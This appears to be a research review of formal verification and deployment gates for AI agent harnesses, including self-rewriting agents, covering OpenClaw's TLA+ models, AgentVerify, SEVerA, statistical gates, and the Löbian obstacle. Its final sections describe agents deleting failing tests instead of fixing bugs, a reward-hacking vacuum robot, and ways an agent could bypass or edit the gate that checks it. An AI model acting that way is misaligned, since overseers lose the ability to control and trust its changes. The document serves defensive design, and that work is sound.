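A language model can also compare code with a specification without using a model checker. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) describes a change to a 717,725-line program that is itself an AI coding agent. Previously, closing a session's window ended the language model's work. The change had to let the work continue in the background and restore the display when the user reopened the window.

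An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a 55-page specification, compared it with the existing code in 14 passes, and made about 85 corrections. It then wrote the new code and compared it with the specification in another 17 passes, which led to 116 corrections. The process stopped after two passes in a row found nothing to correct. The change affected 189 files, took three days and cost $2,430, and nobody reviewed the code. Abenhaïm observed no bugs when he first ran the program or in about thirty later sessions, and the existing unit tests still passed.

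In each pass, a language model interpreted the specification and reported the faults it happened to find. This is not model checking, because no tool searched the program's possible traces. The fifth pass found only two faults, yet the next ten found 62 more, some of which the corrections may have introduced. Two passes that find nothing are therefore weak evidence that no faults remain. If a pass had a 10 percent chance of finding a particular fault, two independent passes would have an 81 percent chance of missing it. Passes by the same language model may also tend to miss the same faults, which would raise that chance.

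The thirty sessions don't rule out hidden defects either, since a fault that affects one session in thirty has a 36 percent chance of not appearing in any of them. Abenhaïm acknowledges that such defects may remain, that this is a single case without a comparison, and that his company distributes the agent.

The task would have suited a temporal check. When a user reopens the window, the program has to show the earlier text before it adds new text that is still arriving. If *replayed* marks the moment when the earlier text is complete and *live* means that new text appears, the rule is

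G(reopen → (¬live W replayed))

A model checker could try every order in which the user closes and reopens the window while text arrives, provided the system model matched the code. The language model's passes may still have been useful for the many requirements that no short formula expresses, such as consistent use of the new components across 189 files.

### Error rates that nobody has reported

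None of these studies measures how well an LTL gate handles AI-written code changes, and no other published study appears to do so. Such a study would have to report how many harmless changes the gate blocks, how many violations it misses, and how long it delays each change.

The available figures don't give an error rate for checking code changes against temporal-logic properties. The success rates for robots and controllers mainly describe the programs that language models write. BMC-Agent's 22 unconfirmed candidates give some idea of false alarms, and the six bugs that only FM-Agent confirmed give some idea of missed violations, but both figures concern contracts inferred for a whole program. Specula's six-hour check of the GCC patch involved a real change, but it is a single case, used TLA+ invariants, and can't provide an error rate.

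Even a low rate of false rejections could make a gate hard to use, and developers might soon start to override it. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 changes break a rule, and the gate catches all 10 but also blocks 5 percent of the harmless changes. It would block about 60 changes, of which about 50 would be harmless.

A useful experiment would collect AI-written changes to one agent harness and add some with known ordering faults, including faults that appear only after a timeout or a crash. People who hadn't seen the changes would write the LTL rules. The researchers would then run the gate with fixed time limits and count unknown verdicts separately.

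## Has this been done to the software of AI agents, including agents that rewrite themselves?

OpenClaw is an open-source platform for personal AI agents that receive messages through chat services and can run commands on their owners' devices. Its permission layer therefore does the same job as the four-state harness. OpenClaw's *Formal verification (security models)* describes TLA+ models, checked with TLC, of the areas where a mistake would do the most damage: authorization, session isolation, tool gating and misconfiguration.

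Anyone with the models can run a check for each claim about the platform. Many claims have two system models. One describes the intended design and should pass, while the other contains a realistic bug for which TLC should return a counterexample.

### A claim and its broken twin

The claim closest to the approval rule concerns commands on a connected device, which OpenClaw calls a node. A command must be on the node's allowlist, and a person must approve it live if the owner has switched approvals on. Each approval is a token, which is meant to prevent reuse.

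The documentation names the checks but doesn't include the TLA+. The running example shows what the passing and broken versions have to contain. In the passing version, an approval creates a token and a launch uses it. The invariant is that no launch happens without an allowed command and an unused token, and TLC finds no reachable state that violates it. An engineer can create a broken version by deleting the step that marks the token as used. TLC then returns a trace with one request, one approval and two launches. This is the same failure as in the retry, except that an attacker could now cause it deliberately by resending an old approval.

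The broken version guards against a vacuous pass, because if the property were vacuous, TLC would find no counterexample in that version either. But the broken version is also written in TLA+, so it tests the property and does not test the platform's real code.

Another pair shows a timing fault. OpenClaw limits how many strangers can have a pending request to talk to the agent. Suppose the limit is three and two requests are pending when two more arrive together. The broken version checks the limit and stores the request in separate steps, so both new requests can pass the check before either is stored, which makes four. The passing version locks the two steps together. An ordinary test would seldom trigger this fault.

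A pass on session isolation means only that messages go where the configuration sends them. By default, all direct messages share one session, because OpenClaw is designed for a personal agent with a single owner. Unless the owner configures strict separation, an inbox with several users could still mix their conversations.

### The missing link to OpenClaw's code

The project acknowledges that its system models do not cover the full TypeScript implementation and can drift from it, that a pass covers only the states TLC explored, and that some claims assume correct deployment and configuration. The repository that held the models is not publicly reachable, so outsiders cannot reproduce the results. The checks also do not run as part of OpenClaw's automatic tests, so a developer could add the retry and every TLA+ check would still pass.

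A copy of an OpenClaw workflow file, *Formal models (informational conformance)*, suggests that the project once had, or at least drafted, a partial link between its code and its models. The copy is on a private server, so it is weak evidence of what OpenClaw ran. The file describes a job that starts whenever someone proposes a change. The job extracts the lists of tool groups from the changed source, compares them with the lists in the system models and runs TLC. If the lists differ, it posts a warning that is "not blocking merges yet".

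Even if the job blocked changes, it would miss the retry. It extracts constants but not control flow, so adding a second call to the launch function would leave the lists unchanged, and TLC would check the old system model again. The job could help with a different mistake, such as adding a shell tool to a group that untrusted users may call. However, it ignores the results for the broken versions, so nobody would notice if one of them began to pass.

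### AgentVerify checks recordings

AgentVerify, the LTL framework whose evidence Dantas and colleagues rate at high risk of bias, is meant for agents in general. The April 2026 preprint offers 23 LTL templates: six for memory, seven for tool calls, five for external skills and five for interactions with people. One template requires approval before a high-risk tool call. Another requires that answers never be deceptive, but a harness has no usable proposition for deception.

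The framework is presented as model checking, but its most successful component analyses recorded runs. Developers add hooks to the agent's software and decide by hand which state each event represents. The tool then builds a system model from the trace of a single run and checks the formulas against it. Like a runtime monitor, it checks whether that run broke a rule, but only after the run is over. The tool never reads the harness's source code, so it cannot find a retry that the recorded run didn't trigger.

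The test used 15 synthetic scenarios and an agent built on GPT-4-turbo with a simulated user. The analysis of recordings scored 13 of 15 (86.67 percent). Simple contracts on each action scored 12, a difference that was not statistically significant. Hand-written rules scored 7, and AgentVerify's own live LTL monitor scored 1. The preprint attributes the monitor's low score to violations that spanned more steps than the monitor could follow. It calls all these scores accuracy, but each method's score and its rate of missed violations add up to 100 percent, so the scores leave out false alarms. These results are not evidence that a deployment gate can find a fault in a harness before release.

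### Proof before adoption

In the system model of the four-state harness, no command could alter the harness. An agent designed to rewrite its own software violates that assumption. The team can instead make the weaker assumption that the harness changes only through the gate, but the gate must then handle a stream of changes that perhaps no person has read.

SEVerA, the system that reuses Agent-C's checker, has such a gate. A language model called the planner writes an agent as a program in Dafny, and the agent may itself call language models or smaller neural networks. SEVerA accepts the program only if Dafny can prove that it satisfies a contract for all valid inputs and all settings of those networks' parameters. With Φ as the precondition, Ψ as the postcondition and θ as the parameters, the condition is

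∀θ ∀x: Φ(x) → Ψ(x, f_θ(x))

Nobody can prove much about a language model's raw output, so Banerjee and colleagues put a guard around each call:

1. The planner gives the call its own contract and writes a fallback, a short program without a language model. Dafny proves that the fallback satisfies the contract.
2. When the agent runs, the guard asks the language model for an answer and tests it against the contract. If the answer fails, the guard reports which conditions it broke and asks again, up to five times in the experiments.
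3. If every answer fails, the guard runs the fallback.

The guard's output always satisfies the contract, so Dafny can assume the contract holds when it checks the rest of the program. Further training cannot invalidate the proof.

In one example, the task is to find an unknown curve from noisy data. The user knows that the curve is at least √x when x is 1 or more, and at least x^0.8 when x is between 0 and 1. The planner first proposed a straight line, ax + b, with a neural network setting a and b between 0 and 1. Dafny rejected this because some of those values break the bounds. For instance, setting both to zero gives a flat line at zero. The planner then proposed a·x^d, with a between 1 and 1.5 and d between 0.5 and 0.8. Every choice in those ranges satisfies the bounds, so the system could train the network without checking again. Training gave a = 1.11 and d = 0.503, which is very close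 to the true curve, √(1.23x).

The table gives results for two of the four kinds of task. In the first, the agent adds annotations that help Dafny verify a program, and altering the program itself is a violation. In the second, the agent serves airline customers and must follow the airline's rules.

| Task and language model | Set-up | Success | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotating programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Language model alone | 73.7% | 8.1% |
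| | Best earlier agent | 86.9% | 4.0% |
| | SEVerA | 97.0% | 0% |
| Airline service, Qwen3-8B | Language model alone | 13.2% | 68.4% |
| | Agent-C | 39.4% | 0% |
| | SEVerA without contracts | 44.7% | 25.5% |
| | SEVerA | 52.6% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, as they did for Agent-C. The higher success rates are more interesting because they suggest that rejecting bad programs early helped the planner find good ones. But the airline test was small. Banerjee and colleagues had 38 tasks left after setting some aside for training and examples, and SEVerA succeeded on 20 of them, compared with 15 for Agent-C.

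SEVerA proves contracts and does not use LTL. For the airline, the contract on each tool call requires Agent-C's checker to accept the call, given the calls so far. Dafny therefore proves that no call can bypass the checker, and the checker verifies the order of events as the agent runs. Such a proof is also useful for the approval rule, since runtime enforcement alone does not cover a path to the launch function that someone forgot to guard.

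Banerjee and colleagues' proof also depends on the unproved assumption that the library functions' contracts and a set of axioms about those functions are correct. They run the agent in Python after an automatic translation from Dafny, and assume that the translation is correct too. The planner makes the agent "self-evolving" by rewriting its program, but it cannot rewrite the user's contract, the library or Dafny.

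### Gates that measure performance

Sengupta traces statistical gates for self-modification back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 Gödel machine, a design that required a proof before each change. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Darwin Gödel Machine uses evidence from failed tasks, rather than proofs, to improve its tools and workflows, with substantial gains. The paper also describes MOSS, which brings source-code rewriting to platforms such as OpenClaw. MOSS tests each change against failures that occurred in use, asks the user before deploying it, and restores the old version if health checks fail.

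Improving on failed tasks can make an agent worse at tasks it used to do well. Cai and colleagues work out when a change is still worth adopting. Let Z be the share of runs that fail, L the gain on failed tasks measured as a share of all tasks, and δ the largest average change allowed on the tasks that already succeed. Rewards run from 0 to 1. In the worst case, the whole of δ is a loss, so

overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z)δ

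If an agent fails a fifth of the time and δ is 0.05, L has to exceed 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, so the average reward on the failures has to rise by more than 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.2. The proposed gate estimates these quantities from a sample of tasks, subtracts margins for error, and adopts the change only if the remaining gain is positive. This bounds the probability of adopting a change that doesn't help.

The rule would probably adopt the retry, because more tasks would succeed after a command hung and the rest would hardly change. Suppose the second launch destroyed files in one run out of 10,000. Even if the reward for that run fell from 1 to 0, the average would fall by only 0.0001, which a small gain elsewhere would outweigh. With a property such as the approval rule, gains elsewhere can't make up for a violation.

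The reward can also be wrong. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) repeats a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner that has to clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot can do so by emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again. A performance gate with that reward would accept this behavior as an improvement.

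Another difficulty is that an agent that keeps proposing changes will eventually get a bad one accepted by luck. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) addresses this with an architecture called SEA, in which the language model stays fixed and a controller accepts or rejects edits to the harness. The controller runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and calculates a cautious lower limit for the change in reward. It adopts the edit if this limit is above zero or below it by no more than a small tolerance, and otherwise keeps the old version. For each decision, it issues a certificate that records the result and the error allowance used, so that the decision can be audited.

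"Anytime-valid" means that the statistics remain correct however often the agent looks at the results. The chance of error allowed for the kth test is proportional to 1/(k log²(k + 1)), which shrinks fast enough to keep the total chance of error within a fixed amount, even over an endless series of tests. The lower limit also includes a correction because a new harness changes the situations the agent meets.

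Sengupta does not claim to prove that the combination is safe. The statistical results the paper draws on assume that the data come from outside, but here the agent's own changes affect the data, and the correction requires a number that may be hard to know. The live coding experiments left this gate out because it took too long, so they don't show how well it works. In single runs, other parts of SEA raised the number of tasks solved, out of 52, from 24 to 28 with one language model and from 29 to 34 with another.

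A team can require both a property check and a performance score before deployment, as long as a good score never overrides a counterexample. The property check should come first, so that the team doesn't measure the performance of versions it can't deploy.

### Rice's theorem and its price

Rice's theorem generalises the halting argument to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has such a property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends this to programs that modify themselves. It treats self-modification as a function that takes one program and returns the next, and proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether that step preserves safety. It concludes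 that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

The conclusion is too strong for a system that checks each change before adopting it. The theorem assumes that the modification step turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. If the step includes a sound checker with a time limit, the system can adopt a new version only when the checker proves it safe in time, and otherwise keep the old one. A system that starts with a safe program then stays safe, so the theorem's assumption fails, but its behaviour can still change at every step. SEVerA works roughly like this, since it treats a proof that doesn't finish in time as a failure.

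However, the gate also rejects some safe changes. Improving the checker cannot eliminate these rejections for all programs, because Rice's theorem rules out a checker that accepts every safe program and rejects every unsafe one. In 33 of the 35 cases in SEVerA's curve-finding experiments, the planner found a program that Dafny could verify. The other two ended with no program to adopt. A team can reduce these rejections by writing the harness with a finite number of states and no open-ended loops in the permission layer. Whether a change is safe is then decidable, though the search may still be too large.

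Gumbau Mezquita anticipates part of this reply. He accepts that an algorithm can check any single finite system, but objects that no algorithm can certify a property across all possible finite systems, and that self-modification might produce any of them. But a gate only needs to certify the version awaiting deployment, whose code it already has, and it can check the next version when that arrives.

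The paper also argues that designs such as proof-carrying code, where a program comes with a proof that the recipient checks, always give up generality, speed or exactness. That is correct, but it matters less for a harness than for the whole agent, because a language model that can write any program can still work behind a permission layer with a few hundred states.

### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that has to approve its successor by proof faces a different limit. Russell and colleagues note that a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot straightforwardly establish the accuracy of systems that work like it, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. This problem is usually called the Löbian obstacle, after a related theorem by Martin Löb.

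Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in a formal system F, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same policy. It cannot examine all the successor's future proofs, so it wants to establish in advance that whatever the successor proves is true. If □φ means "F proves φ", the agent needs F to prove

□φ → φ

for every statement φ. Löb's theorem states that if F proves □φ → φ, then F also proves φ. So if F could prove the formula for every statement, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1, and its proofs would be worthless. The agent could approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, but the successor would then have to choose a weaker one still.

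A fixed outside checker such as TLC or Dafny avoids the problem because it checks every version of the harness, so no version has to prove that another's reasoning is sound. People trust the checker because of its record, its tests and what they know about its design. This is weaker than a proof, but Löb's theorem is no obstacle to it. The harness usually doesn't prove anything anyway, so its successor can be checked like any other program.

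Gumbau Mezquita doubts that outside supervision can end the regress, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would have to be a general AI too, and would then need its own supervisor. This may be true of a supervisor that has to judge everything an agent does. It doesn't apply to a tool that checks whether a proof follows the rules or whether a finite graph contains a bad state, because such a tool can be much simpler than the agent that wrote the program.

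The obstacle returns if the agent can change the checker. If an agent proposed a faster version of Dafny, for example, the old version would have to prove that everything the new one accepts is true. If both versions use the same formal system, Löb's theorem rules out such a proof.

### Keeping the checker out of reach

An agent can disable the checker without deliberately attacking it. Banerjee and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents deleted failing tests instead of fixing the bugs. An agent with access to the gate's files might likewise remove a check it regards as broken.

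In the OpenClaw workflow, a proposed change could delete the step that was supposed to check it. The system models and extraction scripts were in a separate repository, which a change to OpenClaw could not edit. But the workflow file was in the repository under test, and for this type of job GitHub uses the version of the file in the proposed change. To prevent this, the job would have to start from a protected copy of the file.

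SEA separates the parts more carefully. Its controller, which holds the gates and error allowances, is outside the agent. The agent may write tests to guide its search for a bug fix if each test fails on the unrepaired program. The search never uses the tests that measure the final result, so the agent gets no feedback from them that it could use to game the measurement.

The protection is itself a rule about order and access, so a team can model-check it. Let *swap* mean that a new harness goes live and *pass* that the gate has just approved the version that is waiting. The rule then has the same form as the approval rule:

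(¬swap W pass) ∧ G(swap → X(¬swap W pass))

A second rule is that the agent never writes to the gate's files, G ¬(write ∧ gate_file). These should include the checker, the properties, the extraction scripts, the stored results and the program that installs new versions. As before, the system model must allow the agent to request any command. If the agent has a general shell under the same user account as the gate, the counterexample is a single command that edits a gate file. The team can fix this by running the gate on a separate machine, where the agent can submit a proposed version and read only the verdict.

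That machine also needs to be the only one with the credentials to install a new harness. Otherwise the agent could bypass the gate without changing it. Updates to the gate should come from people, who can run both the old and new checkers on the deliberately broken harnesses before switching.
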